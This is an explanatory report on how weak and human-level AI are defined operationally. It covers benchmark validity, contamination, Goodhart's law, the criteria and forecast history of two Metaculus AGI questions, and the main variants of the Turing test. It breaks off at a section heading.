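# Operational Definitions of Weak and Human-Level AI: Turing Tests, Exams, Winograd Schemas and Robotic Assembly

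## What it means to define general AI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers, companies and forecasters give very different dates for its arrival, both because they disagree about the technology and because they mean different things by the name. It is often hard to tell which reason explains a given difference. A prediction can turn out right or wrong only if the forecaster says what observation would count as arrival. Two questions on Metaculus, a website where members of the public assign probabilities to future events, define general AI by a list of tests that one system must pass.

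### Operational definitions

An operational definition replaces a concept with a procedure whose outcome people can observe. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) retells the stock example from psychology courses, which is anger. Nobody can measure anger directly, so the experimenter measures the loudness of a person's voice, or their blood pressure, and treats the reading as the definition of anger for the study. This lets two laboratories compare results, but under the loudness definition, a person who goes quiet when furious does not count as angry.

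The idea of defining a concept by a test comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them. In 1927 he wrote that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations that go with it. His main example was length. A ruler can measure a table but not the distance to the Moon, which scientists infer from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, and that they can share a name only if the two procedures agree wherever both can be carried out. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the full doctrine as extreme and outmoded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), but his warning about shared names still seems right. If one forecaster defines AGI as a system that passes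 certain exams and another defines it as a system that can hold down an office job, they are forecasting different events, and the dates may not be close.

Forecasters especially need operational definitions because someone eventually has to settle each question. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The word "expand" could mean that the driverless taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these might happen months apart. Until someone picks one, nobody can score a forecast of 80%. Scoring forecasters also takes many settled questions, because one outcome is little evidence of whether 70% was a better estimate than 60%.

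Even careful people write ambiguous definitions, including on everyday subjects. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 about whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and an arbiter had to decide.

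Resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling a question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking them with a "clairvoyance test", which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Under this test, a clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly because nobody has said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The guidelines suggest replacing a vague question with several specific ones. For example, one specific replacement for "Will the United States decline as a world power?" is whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

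### AGI and its neighbours

Four labels come up constantly, and in rough terms they mean the following.

- AGI: an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.
- Weak AGI, or "weakly general" AI: one system that is competent at several quite different tasks, without the full human range.
- Human-level AI: machines that match or beat people at all, or nearly all, of the tasks people do. Surveys often call it high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI).
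- Transformative AI: AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities.

None of these definitions is precise enough to settle a bet. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open who decides what work is valuable and how much of it counts as "most". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that definition and argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the people offering them. Part of the problem is that the term combines breadth of ability with level of performance. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates the two by noting that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general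 but barely articulate. Someone who cares about breadth can say that AGI arrived years ago, and someone who expects superhuman performance can deny that it has arrived yet, even if both are right about what each machine can do.

HLMI looks more exact, but its definition changes from survey to survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One version in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) requires only that machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same initials for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out manual work. Its forecasters gave a median date of 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of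 AI Authors* gave a 50% chance by 2047. These were different people answering at different times, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. But when the same 2023 survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference seems to come from the wording.

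Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and wanted it to include systems that lack many human abilities but could, for example, greatly speed up a few important sciences. A more detailed version covers, among other things, AI able to do the work behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people. Karnofsky conceded that even this version leaves plenty of room for judgment.

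### What actually sits the test

Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. An agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running a program or making a move in a game, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The harness is the software around the model that lets it work as an agent. It gives the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

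A test score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and the harness can change the score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a criterion required 90% on this benchmark but did not specify the harness, it would be defensible to say either that GPT-6 Astra met it or that it did not.

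### Construct validity, false passes and false failures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the term in psychology. The concept is needed most when there is no trusted measure to check a test against. A new thermometer can be checked against an old one in the same water, but no one has a trusted direct measure of personality or general intelligence.

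For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. The task or the metric can miss part of the phenomenon. For instance, the American contest exam AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These weaknesses make existing benchmarks a doubtful basis for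 a definition of AGI.

A criterion with poor validity can pass a system that lacks the ability or fail one that has it. If "can cook" means scoring 90% on a multiple-choice quiz about recipes, a program that could not boil an egg might pass. A good cook who writes "fry gently" would fail a written exam if the marker accepts only the word "sauté".

Both errors turn up in serious tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, in which a solution counts only if it passes tests that the model cannot see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not reliably solve, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a perfectly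 good fix that used another name would fail. (The 138 were picked because a model had trouble with them, so the figure doesn't carry over to the whole set. It does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were defective at a minimum.)

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, as before, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes.

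### Contamination

Flawed tests should limit how high a model can legitimately score, so it was suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's reviewers thought nearly impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests depended on a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and the software version that introduced it, details it had apparently learned from published release notes.

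Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to students seeing an exam beforehand, who may not memorise the answers but will certainly do better than students who haven't seen it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists deliberate inclusion as one route among several. A developer who collects text from the web may also unintentionally pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems. Paraphrased or translated test material also contaminates the data, and a filter that looks for exact matches will miss it.

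*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that shows how much a model's scores can rise when its training data includes the test. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on a slightly smaller set that included six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Including the benchmarks therefore raised the average more than half as much as using about eighty times as much clean data did.

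Contamination is also still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four publicly available models a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next questions from the same test, in order and with the reference answers, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, that model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's lower score is best read as a lower bound, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items anyway.

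For a forecasting question, the problem gets worse over time because the criterion stays tied to the same public test while copies and discussions of that test accumulate online. Bean and colleagues advise keeping back a set of unpublished items, but this helps only if someone is willing to maintain the set and run the test when the question is due to be resolved.

### Goodhart's law

Scores can mislead even if no test item ever leaks. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces this wording to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on British universities. An exam, for example, is a weaker measure of what students know after they have spent a year drilling on past papers than when they take it without preparation.

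The AI version is called "benchmaxxing". A developer writes practice problems that resemble the benchmark's, or tunes the model to its answer format, without using the actual test items. One way to detect this is to change the test slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks and then on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models kept most of their ability, but if the pass mark had been 75%, the changes would have turned both passes into failures.

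In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, particularly on how often it is extreme. If very large discrepancies are rare enough, choosing the highest scorer still tends to pick out something good. If they are less rare (a "long tail", in statistical terms), the very top scores are increasingly due to the discrepancy.

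Companies often compete on the same exams and coding benchmarks that forecasting sites use in their questions, so Goodhart's law applies to those questions even though it seems unlikely that any company trains a model to settle one.

### Precision against meaning

Instead of using a test, one could describe the idea itself. A broad description captures what people care about, but they disagree about what it covers, so whether a system meets it is a matter of opinion. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, reported that most people who encountered its one-sentence definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, a mistake he called understandable.

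A precise test has the opposite problem. It is easy to judge, but something can satisfy it in a narrow or irrelevant way. *Best practices for question writing* gives examples. A question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve "yes" if the United States took over Ford, which has a self-driving research division. A question on when AI will reach superhuman skill at the game Angry Birds depends mostly on whether anyone with money and competence tries. Asking when AI could do 100% of jobs may also give a very different date from asking about 99.999%, because a few odd occupations are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

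*Systematizing Epistemics* discusses the choice between specifying a question's details at the start and stating principles that leave the details to a later procedure. Metaculus strongly favours specifying them at the start. It wants criteria that leave little room for discretion, and it normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, though they still make the final ruling. It also strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, because people have already forecast on the original wording. The question on "weakly general" AI opened in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, and its criteria are largely a guess from that time about which tasks a narrow system could not do.

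## Two Metaculus questions and how their criteria combine

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, listed four tests and asked when a single system would be able to pass them all. Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked the same about four harder tests. This report calls these Metaculus questions, numbers 3479 and 5121, the weak question and the strong question. Forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus combines their forecasts. People usually quote the median, the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

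### What a system has to do

To qualify under the weak question, a system must be a single unified piece of software that can do all of the following, each of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize (an award in a former chatbot contest).
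- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the task is to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, although it may train on other mathematics problems that are arguably distinct.
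- Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The strong question has a copy on Manifold, a betting site that runs on play money. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria, under which one system must be able to:

- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to expose the machine.
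- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, without help, given suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read.
- Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually known as MMLU.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each. Generating many answers and keeping the best does not count.

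These tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", a looser standard than the weak question's comparison with a typical graduate. The standard has to be looser because very few people could average 90% across law, medicine, physics and the other MMLU subjects.

The strong question also leaves some criteria to judgment, despite its numerical thresholds. A system has to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus staff consider the test well designed. A task "sufficiently similar" to building the Ferrari is also acceptable. The exam and coding criteria leave no such room for judgment, so a system that scores 89.9% on APPS fails.

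Metaculus strongly discourages edits to open questions, but both of these have changed. The strong question's title now refers to a "general AI system", but its web address still contains "artificial general intelligence", presumably from an earlier title. The weak question's definition changed from "an artificial general intelligence" to "AI system". Its wording for the Turing test, the exam and the game is identical in copies from before and after the edit, so the edit changed a casual reader's impression of the question more than the criteria for resolving it.

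The strong question's criteria must have changed more after it opened on 23 August 2020, because they mention APPS, which only came out in 2021, and specify a "circa-2021" model car. The earliest forecasters were presumably answering a somewhat different question.

### Three ways to settle the questions

Each question resolves by whichever of three routes comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion. The developers of an existing system can make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. Or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can decide by majority vote.

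Only a demonstration requires anyone to run the tests. The developers' statement has to be about these particular criteria, so a company's announcement of AGI under its own definition does not count. The committee has the most discretion. That fits poorly with Metaculus' preference for criteria that leave little to judgment, but it allows a question to resolve when a system is plainly good enough and nobody has tested it on an Atari game.

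The rules also backdate the answer to the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, in a talk, paper, press release or other report. If a committee decided in 2030 that a model announced in 2027 had qualified, the answer would be 2027. A forecaster who expects a long delay before anyone checks should therefore not simply add that delay to the forecast date.

### The slowest criterion sets the date

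Each question requires every criterion to be met. If a line of AI systems first met the four criteria in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2029, the earliest possible answer would be 2029. Further progress on the three criteria already met would not change that date.

The probability of meeting several criteria together can be much lower than the probability of meeting each one. Suppose each of the four criteria has an 80% chance of being met by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If a single advance would deliver all of them, so that either all are met or none are, the chance is 80%. In principle it could be as low as 20%, if no two criteria ever failed together.

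By the same arithmetic, the median date for meeting all four criteria is later than the median date for any one of them. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being met by 2030 and they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is only about 6%. For that chance to be 50%, each criterion would need about an 84% chance.

The real criteria are probably somewhere between these cases. A better language model tends to do better on exams, pronoun resolution and conversation, so those results should rise together. Assembling a model car also depends on cameras, grippers and motor control, which may improve at a different rate.

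How closely the criteria are linked matters much less when one is far less likely to be met than the others. For example, three criteria might have chances of 99%, 99% and 95%, and a fourth 50%. The chance of meeting all four is then 47% if they are independent, and at most 50% however they are linked. Someone who believes that a system can already meet every criterion except the Atari game should focus mostly on that criterion when forecasting.

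Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) relays a March 2026 post in which Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, citing Stefan Schubert, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the game. These claims were informal and unaudited. Even if they are correct, they involve three different models, and the weak question requires one system to meet all four criteria. A single system may do that later than the date by which separate systems have met each criterion, although GPT-4.5 could presumably have done what the two older models did.

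### Does "unified" mean general?

Both questions have a unified-system clause, which requires one system to do everything. Under the weak question, the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing the game. The strong question uses the exam questions and the model car as its examples. According to a note in both questions, the clause is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts, in favour of one applicable to many problems, and is not an extra test of introspection.

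Critics reply that the clause restricts how a system is built but not what it is trained on. Suppose a developer fine-tuned GPT-5, training it further on chosen examples until it could solve SAT problems, resolve Winograd schemas and play Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would do all of these, with no identifiable separate part for playing the game. It could also talk about what it was doing, and the critics add that its explanations would not have to be true, because the note does not require introspection. Yet the system might be good at little else, and fine-tuning on one kind of task can make a network worse at unrelated ones.

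Defenders argue that holding a conversation, doing school mathematics and exploring a video game have so little in common that a system able to do all of them could do a great deal more. They also point to the phrase about being applicable to many problems, which a model trained specifically on four tasks would arguably violate.

Whether passing four different tests implies generality depends on how the system was trained. If a developer trains a model for general use and it then passes all four, the tests are a small sample of its abilities, and it is reasonable to infer that it would pass others. If the developer trained it for those four tests, they may be all it can do. The clause would support the defenders' inference much better if it limited task-specific training. The SAT criterion does this with its cap of ten exams, and the game criterion limits playing time, but the Turing test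 and Winograd criteria have no such limit.

The critics seem to be right about the wording. One defender conceded that a fine-tuned model could probably pass already, but answered that nobody appeared to be making one. That is a fair point about what is likely to happen, since companies have good commercial reasons to build models for general use. But a laboratory could still decide that the publicity was worth the effort, as one critic expected.

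A language model that uses a separate program to play the game is harder to classify. It could describe the game fluently while the other program played, which would satisfy the examples in the clause, but the note about specialised parts seems to exclude it. However, many current agents work by calling other software through a harness, and the clause does not specify how much of the work the central model must do itself.

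The strong question has drawn a similar complaint. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will be comfortable calling whichever system resolves that question AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop truly new capabilities for itself might still qualify. The market stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", but with only seven traders, that figure is little more than a few people's opinion.

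The criteria can also exclude systems that some people already consider general. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task, though he acknowledges that Metaculus sets stronger criteria. Under the Metaculus rules, a model with hundreds of skills would not count as weakly general if it had never learned the game, while a model fine-tuned for four skills could.

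### How the dates have moved

Forecasters moved the weak question's date much earlier in its first few years. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the median went from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records an even earlier Metaculus median, 18 October 2025, on the day that market opened. One trader there bet against 2025, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause.

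That date passed without a resolution. The table gives medians from December 2024 onwards. Most come from Metaculus' own pages, and one from a dated copy kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. A dash means there is no figure for that question on that date.

| Date of the record | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
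| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 13 October 2025 | – | October 2033 | Barnett |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
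| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| November 2026 or later | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved more than sixteen months later. It then moved almost ten months earlier. The strong question's median had been in 2032 or 2033 since the previous October, but after June 2026 it moved nearly three years earlier. Neither question had resolved as of the latest record.

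The forecasts are spread widely around their medians. In June 2026, the middle half of the probability ran from November 2026 to March 2032 on the weak question and from March 2029 to June 2041 on the strong one. In the next record, a quarter of the weak question's probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which was at most a few months after the forecast and may have been before it. Probability on past dates can make sense because a committee could still decide that an already announced system had qualified.

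### Why the date receded while models improved

Mollick's post pointed out that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out, even though the Atari game seemed to be the only criterion left to meet. The median forecast doesn't include forecasters' reasons, so most explanations for the later date are conjecture.

Part of the median forecast's move to a later date is arithmetic, though. In June 2025 the crowd put 25% of its probability before 20 November 2025, 50% before 7 February 2027 and 75% before 4 December 2029. A forecaster with these views who reached the end of November 2025 and learned only that no system had qualified should remove the 25% assigned to past dates and scale up the rest. The new median is the date that used to have 62.5% of the probability before it, halfway between the 50% and 75% marks. That date is about July 2028 if the probability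 between those marks is spread evenly, or somewhat sooner if more of it falls early. The actual median was February 2028 in February 2026 and 23 June 2028 in June 2026.

So the passage of time could account for the median's entire move to a later date, without any bad news about AI. The calculation is rough, because not every forecaster updates regularly, and one who thought an existing system might qualify in retrospect would remove less than the full 25%. It still shows that one should expect a median forecast to move later whenever an event with a good chance of happening soon does not happen.

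Many people conjecture that nobody will run the required tests. This is plausible because a company gains little by limiting a model to 100 hours of an Atari game from 1984, and both questions stay open until about 2200, so nobody faces a pressing deadline. If there is an 80% chance that a capable system exists by some year, but only a 50% chance that anyone ever establishes that it qualifies, the chance of a "yes" for that year is 40%.

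The resolution rules weaken this explanation but don't rule it out. A committee can vote without a demonstration, and the answer is backdated, so late testing need not mean a late date. But by the time someone runs the tests, the developer may have withdrawn the older model, and the committee may find a newer one easier to judge. The answer would then be the date of the first system anyone checked, which could have appeared years after the first system that could have passed.

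The limit on SAT exams in the training data may also matter. A model trained on much of the web has quite possibly seen more than ten, so the models with the best scores may be ineligible, and training on more data makes the problem worse. Forecasters who noticed this would have a reason to predict later dates as the models improved, but it is unknown whether many did.

Disappointing AI progress is a much less plausible explanation for why the date receded. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own figures from March 2025 were also too low. Those who had been too optimistic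 were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little.

Another possibility is that many forecasters are predicting AI progress in general rather than the specific criteria. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might change a date and vote on them. On 30 October 2025 the weak question showed five. A Chinese war over Taiwan led with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. The others concerned published tests of long chains of agent actions, power and export restrictions, and contracts for computing capacity. None was about the Turing test, Winograd schemas, the SAT or Montezuma's Revenge. After June 2026 both medians moved earlier together, although one question requires an old video game and the other a model car. A general change of mind about AI would explain this more readily than news about any single test.

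A third Metaculus question, on how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, makes the mismatch easier to see. At the end of October 2025 its median was 32.8 months. Adding that to the weak question's median puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the first "general AI system", for which the strong question's median on the same page was June 2033. In the record from between July and October 2026, the gap had shrunk to about ten months, but the order was the same. Adding medians is only approximate, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question (357, against about 1,900 for the strong question). The order could even be right, if forecasters expect a system that is intellectually superior to all humans before they expect one that can also assemble a model car.

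## Turing tests, from five-minute chats to two hours of hostile questions

The two Metaculus questions begin with very different Turing tests. Language models have arguably passed the kind required by the weak question, but nobody seems to have published a test of the kind required by the strong one. The term "Turing test" covers both a two-minute game on a website and 24 hours of interviews, so a claim that an AI has "passed the Turing test" means little without details of the test.

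### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" It starts as a party game in which a man and a woman exchange written messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, with a human as the other contestant, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

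Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, treat that comparison as the pass mark, so a machine passes if interrogators catch it no more often than they catch the man. A more famous figure comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a 2014 event, the organisers cited this prediction and announced that the chatbot had passed. But Turing was predicting progress, not setting a standard for passing, and in 1952 he said that a pass was at least 100 years away. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its weak English.

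Turing left most of the practical details open, so anyone who runs a test has to choose them.

### What makes a test easy or hard

In the three-party game, the judge questions a person and a machine side by side and must decide which is human. Many experimenters use a simpler two-party game, in which the judge talks to a single contestant and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2026) argue in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that the three-party game should be harder for a machine, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one contestant is human, so cannot call both human.

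The pass mark also means different things in the two games. Judges who pick the machine half the time in a three-party test are doing no better than guessing, but 50% doesn't mean this in a two-party test. Temtsin and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute chats, which the experimenters counted as a pass. The same judges recognised real people as human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 was less convincing than a person.

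Giving interrogators more time is the most obvious way to make a Turing test harder, although the evidence for its effect is mixed. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarises "Human or Not?", an online game of two-minute chats. Players held over ten million conversations in the first month, and they spotted bot partners 60% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit in their 37 three-party games with GPT-4-Turbo. These games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the interrogator identified the model in all but one. They also ran Turing's original game with men and women, in which only 43% of interrogators identified the man, so the model failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares how often interrogators are wrong in the two games.

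They concluded that the usual five-minute limit stops judges from looking hard enough. Their data only weakly support this, because longer games in the experiment were no more likely to end in a correct answer. Their instructions to the model may have mattered more. They told it to write formally, use at most two sentences, and rarely ask a question back, which is not how most students chat.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the judges' skill and instructions. In 1952 Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. An expert knows where current systems tend to fail and can ask about those weaknesses, while a layperson may spend the whole conversation on hobbies and the weather. The organisers can also tell judges to be hostile, pay them for correct answers or let them practise.

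Finally, the choice of media matters because text hides a machine's voice and face, and speech is still much harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, judges took the best system for a human 37.8% of the time in English, against 86.7% for human speakers. In Chinese, the figures were 36.6% and 70.0%. A system that can pass by text might therefore fail if a judge asks for a voice message. The strong question allows such requests, but the Loebner Silver Prize, on which the weak question is modelled, did not.

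### Four versions of the test

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, sponsored an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the most humanlike program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The first program to fool half the judges by text would have won a silver medal and $25,000, and the first that could also handle sound and images would have won a gold medal and $100,000 (International Herald Tribune, 2001). Nobody won either prize. In 2008 the program Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges. For the final contest the organisers dropped the hidden humans and let the public, including schoolchildren, talk to programs they knew were programs. Mitsuku won that contest, its fifth win, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019).

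The weak question opened four months later, so it refers to a prize that nobody has since had a chance to win. The reference also doesn't settle how long the test should be, because the contest kept changing the length. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003, at least twenty minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes with a pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. The 25-minute format seems the most natural choice because it was the last one used with real judges, but a committee could defend five minutes. The question doesn't define what it means to pass "reliably" either.

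The strong question does not give a pass mark or a number of judges for its two-hour test. Barnett filled most of these gaps in a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means the judges and the human contestants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try their best to expose the machine and the human contestants try their best to show that they are human.

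The fourth version settles a $20,000 bet. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the agreed rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses the judges and the human contestants. All the contestants may invent a life story.

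| | Loebner Silver Prize | Strong question | Barnett's 2022 test | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year | 2 hours | At least 2 hours | 2 hours per interview |
| Judges | Varied, often academics and journalists | Told to expose the machine | AI experts, trying to expose the machine | Three people chosen by a committee |
| Human contestants | No special expertise | Not specified | AI experts, trying to prove they are human | Three people the judges do not know |
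| Media | Text | Text, images and audio | Any, if natural language is possible | Text |
| Pass mark | Fool half the judges | Not specified | Half the judges rate the AI above at least 20% of the humans | Fool two of three judges and do well in a ranking |

Barnett's test is hard because both the judges and the human contestants are experts, but its pass mark is lenient. The AI competes against five humans and only has to avoid last place with half the judges. If the judges could not tell it from a person, each would put it last one time in six, so about 83% of them would rank it above at least one human. The AI can therefore be noticeably less convincing than a person and still pass.

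The bet is stricter on this point. Each judge ranks the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people. A machine exactly as convincing as an average person would pass only somewhat more than half the time, even with ties counting in its favour.

Metaculus forecasters nevertheless thought the bet's test was more likely to be passed soon. In October 2025, forecasters on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. For the 2022 test, the median date was 10 May 2029, and a quarter of the probability lay after October 2033. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly, the chance of a pass before 2030 was about 54%. Since both tests last two hours, the gap may reflect how much harder forecasters think expert judges would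 make the test. It could also reflect who was forecasting, as 525 people had answered the first question and 175 the second.

### What happened when judges had five minutes

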